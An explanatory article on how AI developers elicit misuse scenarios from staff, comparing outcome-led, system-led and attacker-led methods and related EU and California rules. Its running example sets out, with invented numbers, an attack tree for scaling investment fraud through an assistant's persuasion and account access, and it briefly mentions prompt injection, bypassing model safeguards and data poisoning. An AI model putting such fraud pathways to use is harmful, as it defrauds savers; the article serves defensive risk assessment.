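# Structured Methods for Eliciting AI Misuse Scenarios from Developer Staff

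## What a misuse scenario is and what developers use it for

A misuse scenario describes how a particular kind of attacker could use an AI system, through stated steps, to cause a stated harm. Companies that build large general-purpose AI models write these scenarios to help them choose which misuses to test for, because they cannot test for all of them. Scenario elicitation means drawing scenarios from people by a set procedure, such as a workshop with fixed questions or a checklist that participants apply to a diagram of the system. Participants may be outside specialists or developer staff, which here means anyone the company employs, including research engineers, lawyers and the teams that investigate abuse of its products.

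The industry usually calls the wider activity threat modelling, a term borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, defines it as systematically anticipating how various attackers might use advanced AI to cause harm, and mapping the paths to that harm. Elicitation is the part of threat modelling that produces the first written scenarios, which developers later rank, test and build defences against.

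### The parts of a scenario

"Criminals could use AI for fraud" is too vague to be a scenario, because a tester who reads it would not know what to try or what result would matter. The Forum expects a finished threat scenario to include the specific tasks involved, the model capabilities the attacker would exploit and the other tools the attacker would need. Six parts of a scenario cover most of what a developer has to know.

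Suppose a developer is about to release a general assistant that can hold conversations for weeks and operate online accounts for its user. The misuse in this example is large-scale investment fraud.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who acts, with what skill, money and organisation | A small criminal group with experience of fraud and little technical skill |
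| Aim | What the attacker wants | Money from many victims |
| AI capability used | What the system contributes | Long persuasive conversation; operation of online accounts |
| Steps | How the attacker gets from access to harm | Contact many people, win their trust, present a false investment, take payment |
| Target | Who or what the attacker acts against | Private savers |
| Harm | What results, and how much of it | Lost savings across thousands of households |

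A change in one row can alter what the others mean. For example, an organisation that already employs hundreds of people to write to victims would mostly save wages by using the assistant, while two people with no staff could attempt something they couldn't have done before. The assumptions in the first two rows make up the attacker profile. The assistant's uplift is the ability it gives a particular attacker beyond what other tools already provide.

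Uplift is therefore measured against a baseline, and developers choose different ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes several company policies on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI measures assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is the harm expected without generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum describes a third option, in which a developer counts only the risk that its model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which every developer measures against the latest rival and the total risk climbs even though no single release appears to add much. In the fraud example, the assistant might give the two-person group a great deal of uplift over 2021 tools but almost none over a competitor's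 model released last month, so readers can't judge the uplift unless the scenario states its baseline.

### How elicitation differs from testing the model

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a three-stage test of how likely people are to use an AI system, X, for a malicious use, Y. Developers must identify both X and Y before they can begin the test. The system is usually obvious, but the malicious uses are harder to identify because a general-purpose system has "an almost endless universe" of them. Goldstein and Sastry call the work of finding these uses "Stage 0".

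Red-teaming happens in the next stage. Goldstein and Sastry describe it as assigning people to think like an adversarial user. For an AI system, this means trying to make the model produce the harmful behaviour, perhaps by evading its controls. In the case of the hypothetical assistant, somebody proposed investment fraud in the elicitation session, and a red team would then try to make the assistant sustain a deceptive sales conversation.

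AI researchers mostly use "elicitation" to mean capability elicitation, which is getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, added tools, repeated attempts or further training. Goldstein and Sastry note that when testers conclude a model cannot do a task, a better prompt might still have shown that it can. Scenario elicitation draws on people's ideas about misuse, and it typically fails when nobody mentions a particular misuse. That failure needs a different remedy, because better prompting cannot reveal how well a model performs a fraud that no one thought to test.

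In practice, the boundary is less clear than in these definitions. Red-teamers who explore a model without a fixed brief sometimes find uses that no workshop participant predicted, and developers can add these to the list.

### What rests on the list

According to the Frontier Model Forum, threat scenarios directly inform how developers assess risk and what protections they build against different kinds of attacker. This is clearest in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add safeguards.

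Those thresholds come from threat models. Google DeepMind's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for one of them. OpenAI keeps a threat model for every category of risk it tracks and sets its thresholds to match, while Meta ties its thresholds to a written list of threat scenarios. Developers then evaluate whether a model has reached a threshold, and the result determines which safeguards they apply.

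Suppose no path on the developer's list involves fraud. The developer then has no fraud-related reason to include long persuasive conversation or operating accounts in any threshold. The assistant could acquire both abilities, stay below every threshold and go on sale with safeguards designed for other dangers. In practice, this is what Goldstein and Sastry mean when they write that "risk assessment is constrained by threat ideation".

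Evaluators may not test for a misuse that is missing from the list. They might still measure the abilities it requires for another reason, such as a scenario about political manipulation, but they would probably not test persuasion and account operation together. Some developers also study how people use their models after release, which can reveal an unlisted misuse, but only after someone has tried it.

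Developers also leave some scenarios out of their frameworks deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier safety frameworks as most valuable for risks with heightened uplift, a credible path to extreme harm, very large scale (it mentions tens of billions of dollars of economic damage) and effects that are sudden or hard to reverse. A developer might consider investment fraud, decide that it does not meet that standard and leave it to the company's ordinary abuse policies. An outsider who reads only the published framework cannot easily tell whether the developer made that decision or never thought of fraud. METR's survey does not settle the question for fraud either, because it gives each policy's domains as short labels, and a fraud scenario could fall under Google DeepMind's "harmful manipulation" or NVIDIA's "persuasion and manipulation".

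The list also has to look ahead. Developers set thresholds for abilities that their models do not yet have, so the people in the session must imagine what an attacker could do with next year's assistant as well as with the present one. Past incidents help less with that. Goldstein and Sastry offer five ways of finding malicious uses:

- asking experts in different domains;
- analysing past incidents and misuses of related technologies;
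- working down from existing taxonomies of risk;
- considering what concerns policymakers;
- using threat modelling methods to find weak points in high-risk systems.

Incidents, taxonomies and policymakers' concerns mostly yield misuses that somebody has already recorded. To find new ones, a developer depends on experts and threat modelling. Goldstein and Sastry leave a systematic review of methods for finding new misuses outside the scope of their article.

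### What regulators now require

The European Union comes closest to explicitly requiring misuse scenarios. Its AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces a clause under which adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

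Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories first identify the systemic risks that their model poses (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an unofficial copy of the text). Under Measure 2.2, they then develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk, and "appropriate" also applies to the number of scenarios and their level of detail. The glossary defines such a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise. A scenario need not involve an attacker, since one of the four risks that every signatory must consider is loss of control over the model itself. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

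Signatories must then base their risk modelling on these scenarios (Measure 3.3). The Code uses the term "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling", which has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached (Measure 4.1). Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they identified the risks, what their modelling found and what they assumed about how people would use the model. A regulator could therefore see if the set of scenarios was sparse, but the public might not, because it may see only a summary.

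The Code does not include a procedure for producing the scenarios. It mentions expert panels, lay interviews and reviews of past incidents as ways to gather information about a risk, but does not specify who should write the scenarios or how. METR offers developers a template with example wording, and notes in it that the Code does not prescribe that wording.

The obligations applied from 2 August 2025, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

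California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, requires scenarios only by implication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law does not mention scenarios, but a developer needs some idea of how harm would come about in order to set a threshold. A company that writes scenario-building into its framework must then carry it out.

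The two regimes treat investment fraud very differently. In the EU, the nearest specified risk is harmful manipulation, which covers deception and personalised targeting of large populations, particularly in multi-turn conversations. The hypothetical assistant fits that description fairly well, although a developer could still argue about scale. California counts theft by false pretence only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and a single incident could contribute to more than a billion dollars in losses or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A criminal group that supervises the assistant day to day would seem to fall outside the definition, regardless of how much it steals.

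SB 53 remains in force, and the rules around it are still changing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's choices about how to implement it as unfinished. The state has since passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, but by late November 2026 they had relied mainly on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast,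 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), and a bill in Congress that would limit what states can require of developers was still being revised.

### Four places to start

Neither regime specifies how to open the session in which staff produce the scenarios, and there are four main ways to do it. Participants can start from an outcome, choosing a severe harm and working back to what an attacker would need from the model. They can start from the system, asking how someone could abuse each of its parts and abilities. They can start from an attacker, describing an unwanted user in detail and working out what that person would try. Or they can start from a story, using an imagined course of events or an open discussion to find misuses that a more orderly method might miss.

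Developers can start from catastrophic outcomes or from model capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum considers that effective threat modelling typically does both. For the hypothetical assistant, one group might start with thousands of households losing their savings, while another starts with the assistant's ability to operate accounts. If only one group arrives at investment fraud, the developer learns about a possible misuse of the assistant and also that the other starting point can miss it.

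## Working back from a catastrophic outcome

Meta built its frontier safety framework around working back from severe harms, a method it calls "outcomes-led". Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, sets out the procedure.

Meta mainly argues that catastrophic outcomes change more slowly than model capabilities. In October 2026, for example, the company released models that carry details from one conversation to the next and keep working when a task gets hard (Meta, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026). A developer that built its list from model abilities would have to revisit it for every such feature. Fraudsters were taking people's savings long before these features existed, and that harm stays on the list regardless of what the next model can do.

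The method also works well in a short meeting. A general-purpose assistant has so many abilities that participants who went through them one by one could spend most of a day on minor nuisances. If they start with a few grave harms, every path they trace leads to something the developer badly wants to prevent. They can also plan ahead, because Meta includes outcomes that its current models could not help to cause.

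The history of Meta's list partly supports the stability argument. The first version came out in February 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published two months before version 2, reproduces its three cyber outcomes. The fraud outcome barely changed between versions. The first outcome changed much more, from the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network to a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. The old wording described something a model could do, so the revision fits Meta's argument quite well. However, version 2 also added a new domain, loss of control over AI systems. Three outcomes over fourteen months are also a small sample, and Meta reports no comparison with sessions that used a different starting point.

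### From an outcome to a test

Meta holds periodic workshops with experts, including outside specialists where it considers them relevant. For some catastrophic risks, it also expects to work with government officials, who have the specific knowledge to assess them. Participants look for new catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios", Meta's term for real-world events that may be enough to produce an outcome. Meta also draws on literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. It says the format varies but does not specify how many people attend, what questions they answer or how they settle disagreements.

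For each outcome, Meta maps the causal pathways that could lead to it and writes one or more scenarios along them. It then identifies the enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model would need for the scenario to happen, and designs assessments for them.

One of Meta's published examples is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through long-form fraud, extortion and scams. In the scenario, criminals automate work such as choosing victims, writing to them and moving money, at much lower cost or in much less time than they could without frontier AI. The capabilities they need include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help. Meta withholds the detailed steps, but the published parts closely resemble the investment fraud in the running example. A developer that used Meta's list would therefore have a reason to test whether the hypothetical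 assistant can operate accounts for a fraudster.

The assessments show whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. If it could, Meta rates the model high risk and deploys it only with safeguards that bring the risk back down. In the first version of the framework, the main standard was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Few models would meet that standard for fraud, because criminals usually have another way to carry out each step.

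Version 2 may no longer be in force. In October 2026 Meta said that it follows a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that the model card for the Muse Wonder models covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, the same three domains as version 2. Before it added safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the models reached the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. The matching domains suggest that Meta kept much of the April approach, but they don't show that it kept the criteria for choosing outcomes.

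### What the four criteria remove

Under version 2, Meta seeks to consider risks that meet all four of these criteria:

| Criterion | What Meta requires | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway that someone can identify, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | Harms with no known route, and harms that testers cannot yet simulate |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | A fraud against a few dozen people |
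| Net new | An outcome that nobody can currently bring about as described (at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost) without general-purpose AI | Attacks that existing tools make just as easy |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Effects that people feel at once when the outcome occurs, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Slow harms that people could still correct |

To count as "plausible", a scenario must also be possible to simulate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a looser test, under which a risk needs a credible pathway to extreme harm but can be unlikely. The difference matters for harms that are easy to describe but hard to test. Meta gives a sample scenario in which AI directs swarms of commercial drones to injure people, but keeps the scenario off its main list because the available evaluations are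 too immature.

The "net new" test compares the outcome with a world that has no general-purpose AI. This baseline should prevent the "risk creep" that the Forum warns about, since it does not rise when a rival releases a new model. But Meta's definition of its uplift studies lets the control group use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. An outcome could therefore qualify for the list under the first baseline even if a study using the second finds little uplift. The "net new" test also affects which attackers are considered, since some can already cause the harm unaided.

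Fraud does not clearly meet the fourth criterion. Each household is harmed as soon as it loses money, but catastrophic losses build up over months as the number of victims grows, and banks or police may intervene in that time. Meta includes fraud without explaining how it meets the criterion. Another group could apply the same wording and exclude it.

### Finding the step where AI would matter

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report gives more detail on how to work through an outcome once it is on the list. It covers only cyberattacks and draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, so it is industry advice rather than a tested protocol.

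Developers should state their assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources the attack requires, the attacker's ability, and which aims and weaknesses are in scope. They can find worst cases by studying precedents such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. The Forum also suggests expert surveys, and workshops that bring AI researchers together with cybersecurity specialists. Developers then turn each worst case into a detailed scenario with an attacker, techniques and an estimated impact.

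The scenario also divides the attack into a sequence of stages, which security specialists call a kill chain. In one of Meta's tests, the model must get into a network, gain higher permissions, move to other machines and complete its objective. Developers look for bottlenecks, the stages that most obstruct attackers and where AI help would make the most difference. The Forum recommends scenario-planning workshops and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident.

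A kill chain is a single line of stages, but attackers often have several ways to complete a stage. Security engineers show these alternatives in an attack tree. The harm goes at the top, and the branches below it show what the attacker must do. At an AND branch, the attacker needs everything underneath. At an OR branch, any one of the alternatives is enough. A small tree for the hypothetical assistant, with two fraudsters and no staff, might look like this:

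- Thousands of households lose their savings within a year (AND)
  - Reach many savers (OR)
    - Send bulk messages themselves
    - Have the assistant run many online accounts
  - Win each saver's trust over several weeks (OR)
    - Write every message themselves
    - Let the assistant hold the conversations
  - Take payment for a false investment (OR)
    - Handle the payment accounts themselves
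    - Let the assistant operate them

To find the bottleneck, participants can estimate how many households the two fraudsters could handle at each step in a year. If the pair choose one method for each step, an OR branch can handle as many households as the available method with the highest capacity. An AND branch is limited by the part with the lowest capacity, because every victim has to pass through all three steps. The numbers below are invented.

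| Step | Fraudsters do everything | Assistant holds conversations | Assistant also handles payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach savers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Win their trust | 60 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Take payment | 400 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Victims in a year | 60 | 400 | 6,000 |

Conversation is the first bottleneck. The pair can talk to just 60 households, so an assistant that only helped them reach more savers would give them no more victims. When the assistant takes over the conversations, the total rises to 400 and payment becomes the bottleneck. The fraud reaches thousands of households only when the assistant handles both conversations and payments, so a developer that tested persuasion and account operation separately could underestimate the danger of the combination.

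Meta uses bottlenecks in a similar way. For fraud, internal and external experts study how scams work and identify the largest obstacles that new AI capabilities could remove. Meta then creates an evaluation for each capability and sets the performance level that would trigger a high-risk rating. For its other two cyber outcomes, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category stays at the lowest risk level. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and moves to harder tests, which can include automating any stage identified in threat modelling as a current bottleneck.

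This analysis depends on the tree being reasonably complete. If the fraudsters could cheaply hire people to write to victims, conversation would not be much of a bottleneck, and the assistant would add less than the table suggests. Participants who forgot that alternative would get the wrong answer even if they estimated every number correctly.

### Harms that nobody puts at the top

Missing an outcome is more serious than missing a branch, because the group then never analyses that harm at all. Working backwards finds new routes only to harms that someone has already imagined. Using precedents makes this worse, since a group that starts with NotPetya will probably produce an AI-assisted NotPetya. The criteria also exclude gradual harms that participants do think of. For example, people could use the hypothetical assistant to run thousands of small deceptions until, over several years, savers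 stopped trusting honest financial advisers. That damage could be very large, but it would have no single moment of catastrophe and might be partly repairable.

Meta's treatment of loss of control supports the objection. In that domain, the company starts from failures of control, such as losing the ability to monitor an AI system while it operates, rather than from a list of catastrophic harms, because many of those harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable". Meta therefore doesn't work back from the final harm in the domain where it finds such harms hardest to predict. It doesn't explain why unforeseeable harms would be less of a problem in misuse.

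Meta has a reply to each part of the objection. It runs the periodic workshops partly to find new outcomes, and it expects to add some, possibly in new domains. Version 2 shows that Meta does update its list, but it gives little evidence of whether a workshop can find a harm that nobody has described before. The main addition in that version was loss of control, and the Frontier Model Forum had already named dangerous autonomous behaviour as an area of emerging consensus in June 2025, ten months earlier.

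Meta says that gradual or partly remediable harms are still serious and that other safety and integrity processes deal with them. This division of work is reasonable if those processes are strong. However, the framework's thresholds and deployment conditions do not apply to these harms, so readers cannot use the framework to judge how well Meta handles them.

Meta also concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario and that "unknown unknowns" may always remain. It has two partial safeguards. A model can receive the critical rating, the highest of the three, if it introduces new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot adequately assess or limit, but someone has to notice those risks first. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that Meta also monitors live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive. Monitoring finds a misuse only once someone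 tries it, and it protects much less when Meta releases a model's weights, because people can then run the model on their own computers.

Meta's most direct way to find harms missing from its list of catastrophic outcomes is to reverse the method. When a model has new capabilities, Meta runs an additional threat modelling exercise in which participants start with what the model can do and determine whether it creates novel risks.

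## Working forward from the system

When Meta's staff start with what a new model can do, they follow a method that security engineers have used for at least two decades. The engineers draw a diagram of the system and look for ways somebody could abuse each part.

Developer staff are well placed to do this. The engineers who built the hypothetical assistant's features know whether it can run a second account, how long it keeps notes on the people it writes to, and whether its user has to approve a payment. An outside fraud specialist knows how criminals win a saver's trust, but probably doesn't know these details. A drawing of the system also has a finite number of parts, so a group can tell when it has covered them all, which it couldn't do if it were listing catastrophic harms.

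Checklists help keep people from forgetting things. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article from November 2006, warn that a team without one is limited to "what you happen to remember at the time". In their example, they discuss at length the weaknesses of a system that collects sales figures from a company's sales staff, then turn to a ready-made list of questions. The first question on tampering reveals an attack they had overlooked, in which a salesperson submits the same genuine figures twice and wins a trip to Hawaii. Security specialists already knew about this kind of attack, but nothing in the system's description brought it to mind. Hernan and colleagues invented the example, so it illustrates their argument but doesn't test it.

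### Six threats for every part

Their method is STRIDE, named after six types of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (doing something and plausibly denying it), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Participants work through four steps:

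1. Draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the programs, the stored data, the data that moves between them, and the people and services outside. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where trusted parts meet untrusted ones.
2. Take one element of the diagram.
3. Ask whether each type of threat that applies to that kind of element could occur.
4. Record each threat and move to the next element.

Not every threat applies to every element. The right-hand column below follows Hernan and colleagues, and the examples come from the hypothetical assistant.

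| Element | Example | Threats to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside person or service | The user; the user's bank | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | The program that runs the assistant | All six |
| Data store | The assistant's memory | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | A payment instruction to the bank | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

A simple diagram might contain the user, the bank, the assistant, its memory and six one-way flows between them. That gives the group 31 questions to answer.

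The diagram has to be complete, because participants won't ask about an element that nobody drew. In the sales example, the first version of the diagram shows a database that no one reads. Hernan and colleagues add a reader because readers matter for security, even though the customer hadn't mentioned any and a designer might call them out of scope.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends that the meeting last at least two hours, with the first usually spent agreeing on how the system works and the second on threats. Someone should take notes, and a group that runs out of time should split the system into smaller pieces. Each written threat should identify the attacker, any conditions the attack requires, what the attacker does, and who or what is harmed.

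Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices, who might otherwise miss whole types of threat, but cautions that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case their teams found a design problem that might have gone unnoticed until much later. They are Microsoft staff describing their own method, and they give no figures, whereas later experiments counted the threats STRIDE users found.

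### Reversing an intended use

Misuse cases, another technique from security engineering, start from what people want to do with a system. Software designers often describe a planned feature as a "use case", an account of how somebody uses the system to achieve a goal. Sindre and Opdahl invert this idea in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. They define a misuse case as a completed sequence of actions, started by a "mis-actor", that results in loss for the organisation or another stakeholder. They first proposed the technique in 2000, according to their 2008 review, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats*.

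Participants write down the ordinary uses first because, as Sindre and Opdahl put it, "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". They then add the likely mis-actors and describe them as precisely as possible. A designer can infer more about motive from "competitor" than from "crook". Finally, they look for ordinary functions that the misuse relies on. For example, an attacker can flood an online shop with traffic largely through functions that every customer uses.

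In ordinary use, a financial adviser might have the hypothetical assistant keep in touch with clients for several weeks and manage an online account. In the reversed version, the adviser is a fraudster and the clients are victims, but the assistant performs the same two functions. Sindre and Opdahl's full template also has space for the misuser's profile, the steps, the conditions that must hold, the worst outcome and the people who would be harmed, so a completed template contains most of what a developer needs in a misuse scenario.

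Sindre and Opdahl's definition of a misuse case, a function that the system should not allow, fits the assistant less well. They advise participants to leave the choice of defence to the designers, but a designer who blocked long conversations and account access would stop the honest adviser too. The developer wants to prevent people from using permitted functions for a dishonest aim, and the assistant may be unable to detect that aim.

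### Attacks on the system and attacks made with it

The fraud is harder to find with STRIDE. None of the 31 questions leads directly to it, because the two fraudsters are genuine customers who log in with their own passwords and ask the assistant to do things it is allowed to do. They don't steal data or break into anything. A participant could stretch "spoofing" to cover the false identity the fraudsters show to savers, but only if somebody had added savers to the diagram. Separately from the six threat types, Microsoft's meeting guide includes advice to challenge the assumption that every logged-in user means well, which could also lead a team to the fraud.

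*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends that staff consider and record, next to each misuse case, whether an adversary could attack the AI system or use it to attack something or someone else. The paper counts intended users as adversaries if they do harm, so a paying customer can be one.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) calls the two types "effect on model" and "effect on world". One can lead to the other, as when an attacker bypasses a model's safeguards and then uses the model against a third party. Ee and colleagues found that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks involving machine learning, mostly covered the first type. In August 2023 its "Impact" category had only one general entry for misuse with outside effects. A group that took its questions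 from that catalogue would have had almost no prompts about protecting savers, since most were about protecting the model.

Microsoft's advice has moved towards the second type. Its older guide, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, describes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, as the greatest security threat in machine learning. In February 2026 the company published broader guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. Under this guidance, teams first list what they want to protect, including users' safety and trust. They then map how the system really operates: how it assembles prompts and memory, which tools it can use, when it acts on its own and where a person must approve an action. For deliberate misuse, teams ask who the adversary is, what that person wants, and how the system might help, even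 by accident.

The last question would lead a group to investment fraud fairly quickly, but the examples after it are mostly attacks on the system, such as extracting sensitive data with crafted prompts or coercing an AI agent into misusing its tools. The list of things to protect has a similar bias, since savers who never use the assistant fit only under "downstream effects". Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter procedure, tells teams to map misuse scenarios by the adversary's intent, but most of its recommended actions protect the system or limit the damage from its mistakes. Microsoft reports no results from sessions that used either document, so it is hard to know how often participants get as far as considering harm to outsiders.

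### A catalogue and its test

One version of the method for AI systems has been through a small trial. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a tool called ThreatFinderAI, which organises the work around assets, the data and functions that a team wants to protect. It has seven steps:

1. Users choose a key asset and a security goal, such as keeping customer data confidential.
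2. They draw the system with a library of symbols for AI components.
3. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in published catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS.
5. Users go through the suggestions and keep the relevant ones.
6. They choose countermeasures, again from suggestions.
7. Experts estimate best-case and worst-case losses, and the tool simulates the remaining financial risk.

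For the trial, four specialists in cybersecurity, AI security and data science modelled a healthcare data platform and found 44 threats. Seven people with no stated cybersecurity knowledge, including two data scientists, a pharmacist and a lawyer, then modelled the same platform with the tool. The specialists judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one software graduate and the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the assets. Von der Assen and colleagues later write more broadly that participants identified all potential threats, but they give no counts for the other three. Participants scored the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100.

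This is encouraging for a developer whose staff are mostly not security specialists. But the tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 that the specialists had found, so participants had to recognise the right answers rather than think of them. The study had no comparison group working without the tool. Von der Assen and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant threats participants kept, although they acknowledge that users still have to discard some suggestions.

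The tool covers only attacks on the system. In a separate case study, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters for its clients. The tool suggested six threats to the confidentiality of customer information, and the team prioritized two: sensitive data leaking through the prompt and sensitive data appearing in the output. These are sensible concerns for a law firm, but a fraud scenario would need a catalogue of attacks on the outside world. Ee and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers build one, with limited public access so that it would not help attackers.

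### The assistant, part by part

Until such a catalogue exists, staff can ask both kinds of question about each capability themselves. The table below applies them to three of the assistant's capabilities and adds a column for limits, which the engineers probably know best.

| Capability | How could someone attack the assistant through it? | How could its user harm others with it? | Which limits matter? |
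|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Hide instructions in text that the assistant reads | Win the trust of many savers over several weeks | Whether it can write to strangers, and to how many |
| Memory | Read or alter what it has stored about its user | Keep track of each victim's finances and of what the victim believes | How long it keeps notes on other people |
| Account access | Trick it into moving its user's money | Run false identities and handle payments | Which accounts it can operate, and what a person must approve |

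STRIDE would produce most of the answers in the first column. The fraud is in the second column, but it is spread across three rows, so a group that reads one row at a time could miss it. Separate tests of persuasion and account operation could miss it for the same reason. Hernan and colleagues concede that STRIDE has a similar weakness, because threats often appear only when engineers join systems together.

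Participants therefore also have to consider combinations of capabilities. Three capabilities make three pairs and one set of three, but ten make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, far too many to cover in a two-hour meeting.

### Too many uses to list

A general-purpose model has many more than ten capabilities, and Ee and colleagues accept that the uses and risks of such systems are "difficult to identify in full". If participants cannot list all the uses, they cannot reverse them all into misuse cases, and the finite diagram that made the method attractive starts to look misleading. For example, the assistant's diagram has one box for conversation, but that box covers fraud, blackmail, political manipulation and everything else people do by talking.

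Defenders of the method can reply that participants do not need a list of every use. Barrett and colleagues designed their guidance so that developers could assess a system before they were certain how people would use it. The assistant acts on the world largely through its tools, and someone at the company decided what each tool may do. If the assistant can operate only its user's own verified accounts, participants can set aside every scenario in which the assistant itself runs thousands of false identities. If it cannot message strangers first, the fraudsters must find their victims some other way.

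For the remaining scenarios, Microsoft advises teams to set priorities by impact and not to multiply impact by likelihood, because an event that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a product with users worldwide. Ranking by impact stops a group from dropping every scenario that seems unlikely.

The reply works well for a finished product but much less well for the model inside it. A developer that sells access to a model, or releases its weights, does not control which tools other companies connect to it. Ee and colleagues note that after OpenAI launched GPT-4, outside developers began using it to build autonomous agents. Staff who diagrammed only OpenAI's own product could have left those agents out.

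Any list of permissions also goes out of date. Shostack + Friends, the firm of Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the 2006 STRIDE article, argues that AI is changing too quickly for static lists of threats to remain useful. The firm has a commercial interest in this argument, which it makes in an announcement for its own course, but Barrett and colleagues also want staff to look for misuse cases at every major stage of development and to repeat the exercise at least once a year.

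Repeating the exercise does not solve the problem of conversation, because engineers can list the accounts the assistant may operate but have no comparable list of what it could persuade someone to believe. To make the conversation row manageable, participants need to know who is using the assistant and what that person wants, the first two of Microsoft's three questions.

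## Starting from the attacker

Most people would use the hypothetical assistant's fluent Portuguese for harmless things, such as writing to a landlord in Lisbon. A fraudster who grew up there would gain little from it, but two fraudsters who speak only English could use it to reach savers they couldn't have written to before. A group should start from the attacker because the capability is the same in each case, and the group can't judge a scenario until it knows who is using it.

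Security engineers make the same argument about defences. *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)* (Mead, 2017), a course from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches that a system can only be "secure against attacker A with resources R", with some probability and under some conditions. *Here's Johnny* (Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues, 2011) applies the point to likelihood. A public catalogue gives one type of attack a high likelihood, provided the attacker meets certain prerequisites. That rating may be meaningless, because an unskilled attacker may never meet the prerequisites and a skilled one may have no interest in the system.

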